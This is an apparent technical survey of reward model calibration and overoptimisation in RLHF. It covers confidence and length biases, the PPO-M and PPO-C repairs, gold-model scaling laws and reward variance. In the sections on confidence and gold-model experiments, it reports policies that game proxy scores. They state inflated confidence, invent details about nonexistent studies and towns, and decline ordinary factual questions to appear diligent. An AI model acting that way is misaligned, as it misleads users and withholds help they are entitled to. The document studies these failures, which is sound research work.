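Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. It doesn't guarantee calibration within groups left off the list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hallucinations. If medicine is on the list, the predicted probabilities must be right on average for medical questions.

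### Higher scores for claiming to be sure

"Calibration" can refer to a policy's stated confidence or to the score a reward model returns. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers a policy gives with a confidence of 8 out of 10 are correct. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that errors in the reward score cause errors in the policy's stated confidence.

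One experiment used RewardBench's pairs of chosen and rejected responses, with an added instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10. Each response then had a confidence line appended, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

ArmoRM, a public reward model, ranked 92 percent of the unmodified pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41 percent when the rejected response had a high confidence number and the chosen one had a low number. Leng and colleagues also compared each response with a copy that differed only in the confidence number. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher for 97 percent of the chosen responses and 87 percent of the rejected ones. For a second reward model, built on Llama 3, the figures were 97 and 94 percent. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained directly on preferences, and its probabilities can serve as scores. Its bias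 was much weaker, with figures of 60 and 59 percent.

A rejected response is only worse than the one it was paired with, so high confidence in it is sometimes justified. But the first two models gave higher scores to confident responses almost regardless of whether the response was the chosen or the rejected one. Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data for reward models rarely contain confidence statements, so reward models don't learn from them when confidence is deserved.

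Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When they hedged the correct answer this way, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly.

### Two repairs: PPO-M and PPO-C

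PPO-M repairs the reward model before PPO begins. For each pair in a preference dataset, Leng and colleagues made four versions: the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, each with a high number $h$ and a low number $l$. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to lower the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h) - r(y_c,l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l) - r(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term rewards high confidence in the better response, and the second rewards low confidence in the worse one. The researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in quality, because rejection is not a reliable sign that a response is wrong when the two are close in quality.

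After this training, the Llama-based reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for 38 percent of rejected responses, down from 94 percent. The figure for chosen responses fell from 97 to 64 percent, so the training also removed some deserved credit for confidence. Accuracy on unmodified pairs barely changed, from 83 to 82 percent.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining text to get $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $m$ of past scores. After each batch, the new $m$ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean score. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

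$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5)$$

which rearranges to $r - m = 2s(\hat r - m)$. The stated confidence therefore works like the size of a bet that the response is better than average. Say $m$ is 1. A response that scores 3 earns 4.6 if the policy claims 9 out of 10, and 1.8 if it claims 2. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 with the higher claim and 0.6 with the lower.

This removes the reward model's bias toward confidence lines, but the formula doesn't make honest confidence the best choice. The reward is linear in $s$, so when a policy's expected score is above average, it maximizes its reward by stating a confidence of 10 out of 10, even if it has only a 70 percent chance of being right. PPO-C also uses one running average for all prompts, although scores have no common zero point across prompts. If the reward model scores every response to a prompt highly, PPO-C rewards confidence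 in the wrong answers too.

### Did the policies become better calibrated?

Leng and colleagues trained policies based on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. For both repairs, they added the request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They also ran an ablation with the same requests but the original reward model, which shows how the uncorrected bias affects PPO training.

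The table averages their results over six question sets on mathematics, science, common sense, counting, professional knowledge and popular misconceptions. The policies reasoned step by step before answering. ECE here measures the calibration of the policy's stated confidence. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

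| Training | Llama3 ECE | Llama3 AUC | Llama3 accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUC | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.35 | 0.57 | 58% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 63% |
| Confidence requests, original reward model | 0.35 | 0.54 | 64% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 64% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 63% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 64% |

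On Llama3-8B, the ablation suggests that PPO passed the bias on to the policy. Adding confidence requests while keeping the original reward model raised ECE from 0.30 to 0.35 with almost no change in accuracy. On the counting questions, this policy had an accuracy of 0.663. Its ECE of 0.337 and AUC of 0.5 are exactly what it would get by always giving its confidence as 10 out of 10. On Mistral-7B, which had a different reward model, the requests made almost no difference.

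Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with the starting model, but ECE fell in 9 of their 12 Llama3 comparisons, counting both step-by-step and direct answers. Part of the fall may reflect higher accuracy, as with the always-certain reward model on RewardBench 2.

The best evidence for PPO-M is the comparison with the ablation, since only the reward model differs. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.26 on Llama3 and from 0.33 to 0.27 on Mistral. Neither repair noticeably reduced accuracy or scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general chat ability. But on Llama3 neither repair improved AUC over ordinary PPO, so the policies stated lower confidence, but that confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When answering grade-school mathematics problems directly, every policy was right only about a tenth of the time and had an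 ECE of 0.8 or more.

Adding the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO) worked better. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Mistral with step-by-step answers, average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data produced part of this gain, reaching an ECE of 0.24 and an AUC of 0.61.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models keep stating a few high confidence values even when the reward explicitly penalises miscalibration, because they rarely produce other values during training. Supervised training on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning improved the results of all five reinforcement learning methods tested. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for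 confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the choice of reward for correctness can also affect how overconfident a policy is after training.

A policy's statements can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. The ECE of its answer probabilities rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant.

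### Subtracting what length predicts

The bias toward longer responses is more familiar. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct for it after scoring, without new labels or retraining. They assume that a score is the sum of the response's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus at a given length by averaging the scores of many responses of about that length, then subtract this average from the score of each response of that length.

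Suppose response A has 900 characters and scores 2.6, while response B has 300 characters and scores 2.0. In a large collection of scored responses, those near 900 characters average 1.9 and those near 300 average 0.8. Subtracting these averages leaves A with 0.7 and B with 1.2. A led by 0.6 before the subtraction and trails by 0.5 after it, so the predicted share of people who prefer A falls from 65 to 38 percent.

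A narrow window of lengths may contain too few responses, and a wide one averages out real changes in the bonus. The main version of the method therefore fits a weighted straight line around each length, giving nearby responses more weight and outliers less. It processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. This fails when the task needs detail or when many of the short responses are incomplete. In the example, long responses scored 1.1 points higher on average. If 0.7 of that reflected better answers, the real length bonus was only 0.4. A should then still have won by 0.2, and the correction would have reversed a correct ranking.

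Preference data can't show how much of the difference is real. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response was longer in 58 percent of its test pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. Longer answers may have been better, or the raters may have had the same bias as the reward model. Zhao and colleagues train a small network to predict scores from length, then train the reward model to give scores uncorrelated with those predictions. Their reward model became more accurate where the chosen response was shorter and less accurate where it was longer. Overall accuracy fell slightly, so that figure alone would have hidden the improvement. *CoLD* (2025) describes Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which separates length from quality and adjusts how much length counts for each prompt.

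Huang and colleagues combined their regression with a simple length penalty and raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points. The regression alone cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Using the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO raised the resulting policies' win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 for Gemma 2. Those win rates were adjusted for length, which favours a method that discounts length.

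The correction also pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. On grade-school mathematics, all five favoured longer responses after the correction, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

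Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise correct ones, and remove it before the model calculates the score, so they don't need to estimate a length curve. With 64 candidates per prompt on AlpacaEval, this reduced the average within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and it improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five reward models. Average best-of-N accuracy on mathematics rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. They also found that several recent reward models, trained on data meant to remove length bias, had overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

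### Scores that favour one model's style

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) groups responses by the language model that wrote them and compares reward scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The reward models overrated some language models, notably a version of Gemma 2 trained on preferences.

To correct the overrating, they add a constant to all the overrated model's scores. They choose the constant so that the win rate predicted by the reward model matches the one implied by the Arena ratings. They then relabel pairs of responses with the adjusted scores and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels.

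The average score of five reward models on the benchmark RM-Bench rose by 0.74 points. Fine-tuning on the unadjusted labels raised it by about 0.1 points, so most of this small improvement came from the correction. The model with the largest initial mismatch gained 1.6 points, and the one with the smallest lost 0.3.

A single constant for each language model averages over types of prompt, and the mismatch was much larger for factual questions than for mathematics. Fitting a separate constant for each type added another 0.9 points for the one reward model tested. The single constant also reversed a preference for emojis, which appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen training responses as in the rejected ones before the correction and 0.6 times as often afterwards.

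### A length penalty that raises confidence

Lamparth and colleagues show that a fix for one bias can strengthen another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value function. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens.

As the length penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. Without the penalty, confidence stayed at its starting level, so this reward model did not make the policy overconfident by itself.

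Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't reliably reveal this kind of failure, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the same repaired reward model has identical test results in four cases that differ only in the reference policy. Optimising its score removes the bias cleanly in one case, but in the others it shifts the bias to another feature or lowers true quality. They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with at least two reference policies, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting responses. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found too little reported about any of them to rule out a shift to another bias.

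## The gold reward model experiment: what best-of-N and PPO gain from an imperfect score

To see how optimisation affects true quality, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as the optimised score rises. If they use human judges, they need new labels for every value of N and every stage of a PPO run, and many labels each time because the differences are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model, whose score counts as true quality by definition.

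### A large reward model as the judge

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. The policy was a GPT-3 model, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. It wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model compared them. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 comparisons, held back 10 percent for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the proxies' scores with best-of-N and with PPO, and used the gold model to score the results.

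A higher proxy score can come with a lower gold score, as it did for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Using a proxy with 12 million parameters, best-of-N returned "A sponge" at N = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100, it returned a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At N = 30,000, the answer was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

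### The two curves

On average, the gold score first rises and then falls. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gains in gold score fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the method and the proxy. The first controls how fast the gold score rises early on, and the second how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at $d = a/(2b)$, with a height of $a^2/(4b)$. The PPO peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a height of $b$ times that distance.

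With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-N, the gain is 0.99 at N = 16, peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400, and is still 1.16 at N = 60,000. The gain falls slowly because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the data they started from is weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and only then collected data up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the formula predicted the gold scores well. For PPO, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for the very start of training.

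Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In the PPO fits, $a$ had the same value for proxies of every size, while $b$ shrank as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but proxies of all sizes performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. Overoptimisation depended much more on the proxy than on the policy.

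### The same score, a different distance

The gold score peaks and then declines at a much higher KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-N. Best-of-N samples from the starting policy however large N is. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes in wording that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

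Theory also suggests that best-of-N is hard to beat on this measure. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of text generation, the output distribution of best-of-N approaches the one with the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N achieved nearly optimal trade-offs between win rate and divergence in several small worked examples.

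When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO gained less gold score at first for the same rise in proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. Ten nats is very large for best-of-N, whereas Bai and colleagues trained policies with PPO to as much as about 100 nats.

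### Rescaling the scores after the runs

Gao and colleagues always labeled whichever response had the higher gold score as the winner, however small the lead. A near-tie therefore produced the same label as a clear win, which tends to make the score gaps too wide in a reward model trained on those labels.

The researchers corrected this after the runs. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made them best predict a set of soft labels, which are the gold model's probabilities that response A is better than response B. This improves pairwise calibration on ordinary responses as much as multiplying by a single constant can.

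Rescaling the scores before optimising them could not have changed the best-of-N results, because multiplying by a positive constant preserves the order of the responses. A better scale therefore can't move the value of N at which the gold score peaks. Every fall in the gold score as N increases comes from scores that rank responses in the wrong order.

Gao and colleagues expected little or no effect on PPO. PPO updated the policy with Adam, an optimisation algorithm that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it largely cancels a factor common to all the rewards. Errors that distort some gaps between rewards more than others would still matter. The argument also depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$, which was 0 in all but one set of runs.

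When training includes a KL penalty, rescaling the scores changes their weight relative to the penalty, and Adam can't undo that. If recalibration halves every gap between scores, the developer also has to halve $\beta$ to aim at the same policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before training with a KL penalty, to keep their scale consistent.

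### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$. With a larger penalty, the policy stopped diverging from the initial policy sooner, but its gold score at any given divergence was about the same as without a penalty, so the effect resembled ending training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

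*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and proposes replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization. The method discourages steep gradients, on the theory that a proxy is less accurate where small changes to a response sharply change its score. In the paper's experiments, gradient regularization achieved higher win rates than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as the judge.

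In a newer gold-model experiment, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with RLOO, a relative of PPO that has no value function. With $\beta$ at 0.005, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off instead of falling. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold score, both measured in standard deviations.

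Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. Their evidence is that the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak in an exploratory run at $\beta = 0.001$, and at most 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$ and $0.05$. But in the main runs it fell by between 0 and 0.10, so some of them lost more than the exploratory run with the looser penalty. The runs therefore don't establish that the penalty caused the plateau, though this explanation fits the finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy can stop before its gold score starts to fall.

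### What independent noise predicts

How much of the gap between proxy and gold scores would exist even if the proxy's errors were harmless noise? Suppose the score is $S = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an error independent of it, and both follow normal distributions. Let

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The covariance of $X$ and $S$ is $\text{Var}(X)$, because the error is independent of quality. The covariance of $X - \lambda S$ and $S$ is therefore $\text{Var}(X) - \lambda\,\text{Var}(S) = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so knowing $S$ reveals nothing about $X - \lambda S$, and its expected value stays at its overall average. Rearranging gives

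$$E[X \mid S = s] = E[X] + \lambda\,\big(s - E[S]\big)$$

If a response's score is above average by some amount, its expected quality is above average by only a fraction $\lambda$ of that amount. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when the noise is not normal, as long as it is bounded and very small.

Let quality and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, so that $\lambda = 1/2$. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. On average, the highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 therefore raises the score by $1.77 \times 1.41$, or about 2.5, and true quality by half of that, about 1.25. Choosing by true quality would gain 1.77. At N = 32, the gains are 2.93 in score and 1.46 in quality.

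The proxy in this example puts 75 percent of random pairs in the right order. Its errors cancel out in the reference policy's average score, which is therefore correct. The average becomes too high only after selection, because the response with the highest score tends to have an error in its favor as well as high quality.

Multiplying every score's distance from the mean by $\lambda$ would make the score equal to expected quality. The prediction for best-of-16 would then be correct, but best-of-N would still return the same response. PPO with a KL penalty would have a different optimal policy unless $\beta$ changed too.

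### Why noise of this kind can't cause a decline

Since $\lambda$ is positive, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Increasing N in best-of-N raises the expected score, so it must raise expected quality too. More noise makes this gain smaller but never negative, so the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause.

One possible cause of the fall in gold score is heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this case. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be errors that depend on the response. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point more length stops helping. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops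 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

On this reading, $b$ mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar responses, while ordinary noise makes $a$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score. Larger proxies would then have a smaller $b$ because they fail less badly outside their training data. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not separate the two kinds of error experimentally.

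Wang and colleagues found errors of the second kind in their proxies. One proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, whether or not they were true. When asked about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, policies trained with this proxy invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. The other proxy gave high scores to visible diligence, and policies trained with it left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Independent noise couldn't have produced either behavior, because with such noise a type of response scores higher on average only if it is better.

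The decline also appears when people judge the outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and asked people to compare the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

If unfamiliar responses are the problem, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help, as Bai and colleagues did each week. Gao and colleagues extend their PPO formula to $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$ with a new reward model:

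$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Five rounds would gain $1.6\,bd$ more than one round. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. It also can't hold for very large $k$, because the gain it predicts grows without limit.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

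Training a proxy on more comparisons makes it better, so it should also be safe to optimise the proxy further. In Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 experiments, the share of the proxy score's gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score fell from 42 percent with 5,000 comparisons to 25 percent with 20,000 and 17 percent with 80,000. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of data, but found no clean formula for its effect.

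Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. The most that any policy can gain over the reference policy is then

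$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is lowest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, so the budget limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data set a separate limit. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even a perfect choice among $2pM$ normal draws gains no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

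Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this bound. Their construction compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. For large budgets and datasets, it gains nearly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about 1.4 of the maximum. The result also holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

The proof's proxy scores each response by its expected true quality given the comparisons, like the shrunken score in the earlier example. Its average score therefore always equals average true quality, and a larger KL budget can't make the policy worse. The theory explains why gains level off when data run out, but not why they reverse.

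To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-N reached at any N. They fitted a straight line to these gains against $\sqrt{\log M}$.

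With noise-free labels, the line against $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gains ($R^2$). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, it accounted for about 95 to 96 percent. Lines against $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. A line against $\log M$ did almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Improvement therefore takes a lot of data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

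The fits test the effect of $M$ but not the effect of $K$, which rests on the theory and the earlier curves. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts, and part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Instead of running reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses with the exponential formula for PPO's ideal policy. This gave similar fits, but it can't show what happens when a policy starts to write responses that the reference policy almost never would.

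The practical rule is to let the KL budget grow in proportion to $\log M$. Slower growth leaves possible gains unused, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so ten times as many comparisons allow at most about ten times as many samples, or 2.3 extra nats. The construction in the proof supports a more cautious figure of about three times as many samples. The rule gives no starting value, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer has to find a budget that works before adjusting it as the data grow. A budget found with best-of-N doesn't carry over to PPO, which needs more divergence for the same gain.

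### Limits of a gold model

A gold model makes true quality easy to measure, but only if we assume its scores are right. In the riddle example, that means treating the pothole as a better answer than the sponge, because the gold model scored it higher. Gao and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation. Their experiment measures how the proxy departs from the gold model, but not any further loss from the difference between the gold model and what people want.

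The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share, a limitation it has in common with Bai and colleagues' test with two reward models. Gao and colleagues built the gold model, the proxies and the policies from the same GPT-3 family, which makes shared errors more likely. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families, which agreed with each other on 91 percent of test pairs. Judges from other families agreed with the gold score on 85 to 87 percent. This is a useful check, but the judges are also language models and could share some of the gold models' errors.

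A gold model that agrees with people on ordinary responses may also stop agreeing with them once a policy has optimised its output. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit stories, and it picked the story with more votes in 79 percent of held-out pairs. They used it to compare proxies that reason in writing before choosing the better story with proxies that choose immediately. Policies trained with the second kind reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight settings. In one of those seven, 94 percent of the policy's stories began with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare stories from two of the settings, and it preferred those from the supposedly better policies in only 42 of 80 cases.

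## A reward model that ranks perfectly and still trains slowly

In reinforcement learning, a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can improve a policy more slowly than one that gets a third of the pairs wrong. Best-of-N, by contrast, depends only on the order of the scores, so it returns the same response under any rescaling that preserves that order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that developers don't need to train a reward model to get the gaps between scores right, because its purpose is to find better responses and a correct order is enough for that. This argument holds for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning.

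### The case for order alone

Sun and colleagues ask only for order consistency. If $r$ is true quality and $\hat r$ is the learned score, then for any two responses A and B of different quality

$$\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big)\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) > 0$$

This is the same as requiring $\hat r$ to be a strictly increasing function of $r$. They say it is sufficient for sampling-based optimisation, which includes best-of-N, and for contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm tries to pick the action with the highest reward for each situation.

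A Bradley–Terry model is trained to predict the probability of each preference as well as its direction, which Sun and colleagues think may be harder than predicting direction alone. They propose an ordinary binary classifier instead. Every chosen response gets the label 1 and every rejected response gets the label 0, and training ignores which responses were paired. The score is the classifier's log-odds for the label 1. It therefore reflects how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, whereas the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how likely one response is to beat the other.

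Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and labelers compare each one equally often with the other three. The responses win 15, 37, 63 and 85 percent of their comparisons, so a perfect classifier would give them log-odds scores of −1.77, −0.52, 0.52 and 1.77. The order is the same, but the gaps are now 1.25, 1.04 and 1.25 instead of 1 each, and different opponents would change them again. The developer can use any classifier, including a tree model, but the scores are no longer calibrated for pairwise comparisons.

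The definition of order consistency also covers responses to different prompts, but the usual preference data don't determine how to rank them. Sun and colleagues suggest asking labelers to compare responses across prompts. They prove that these labels are, on average, correct at least as often as labels for responses to the same prompt if the quality of responses to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and labelers make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes them easier to rank.

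Even a correct order across all prompts isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because PPO maximises an average score, and an increasing transformation of the scores can reverse the order of two averages. If one policy always writes responses of quality 1, and another writes responses of quality 0 half the time and 3 the other half, their averages are 1 and 1.5. Taking the square root of every score keeps the responses in order but changes the averages to 1 and 0.87.

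This matters because a KL penalty or a limited number of updates keeps the policy from reaching the point where it writes only the best response to each prompt. If training always got that far, the difference wouldn't matter, since both scores rank the same response first.

### Nearly equal scores give a nearly zero gradient

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how quickly a policy improves. They measure reward variance, the variance of the score over the responses that a policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt $x$. It equals half the average squared score gap between two independent responses:

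$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Rank accuracy depends only on the signs of these gaps in reward. The signs don't affect reward variance, which depends on the sizes of the gaps and on the policy. A gap adds little to the variance unless the policy is likely to write both responses.

Reward variance limits the size of each update. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of the average score for a prompt is

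$$\nabla_\theta E[r] = E\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\bar r$ is the average score. Each response pushes the parameters in the direction that would make it more probable, with a force equal to its score minus the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every one of these forces is close to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

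A small gradient at the start wouldn't prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't, because the higher derivatives of the objective also become small when reward variance is low. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise average quality on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

$$C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

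The result applies to true quality as well as to the score. $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The theorem gives a minimum training time, so a policy can still train slowly with a high-variance reward model. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which no real training run has.

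In the earlier example, the first reward model scored responses A to D at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second scored them at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. If the starting policy instead writes A, B and C about a third of the time each, and D once in a thousand responses, the reward variance is 0.67 for the first model and 0.015 for the second. With $C$ unchanged, the minimum training time is about 3.5 times as long for the second model.

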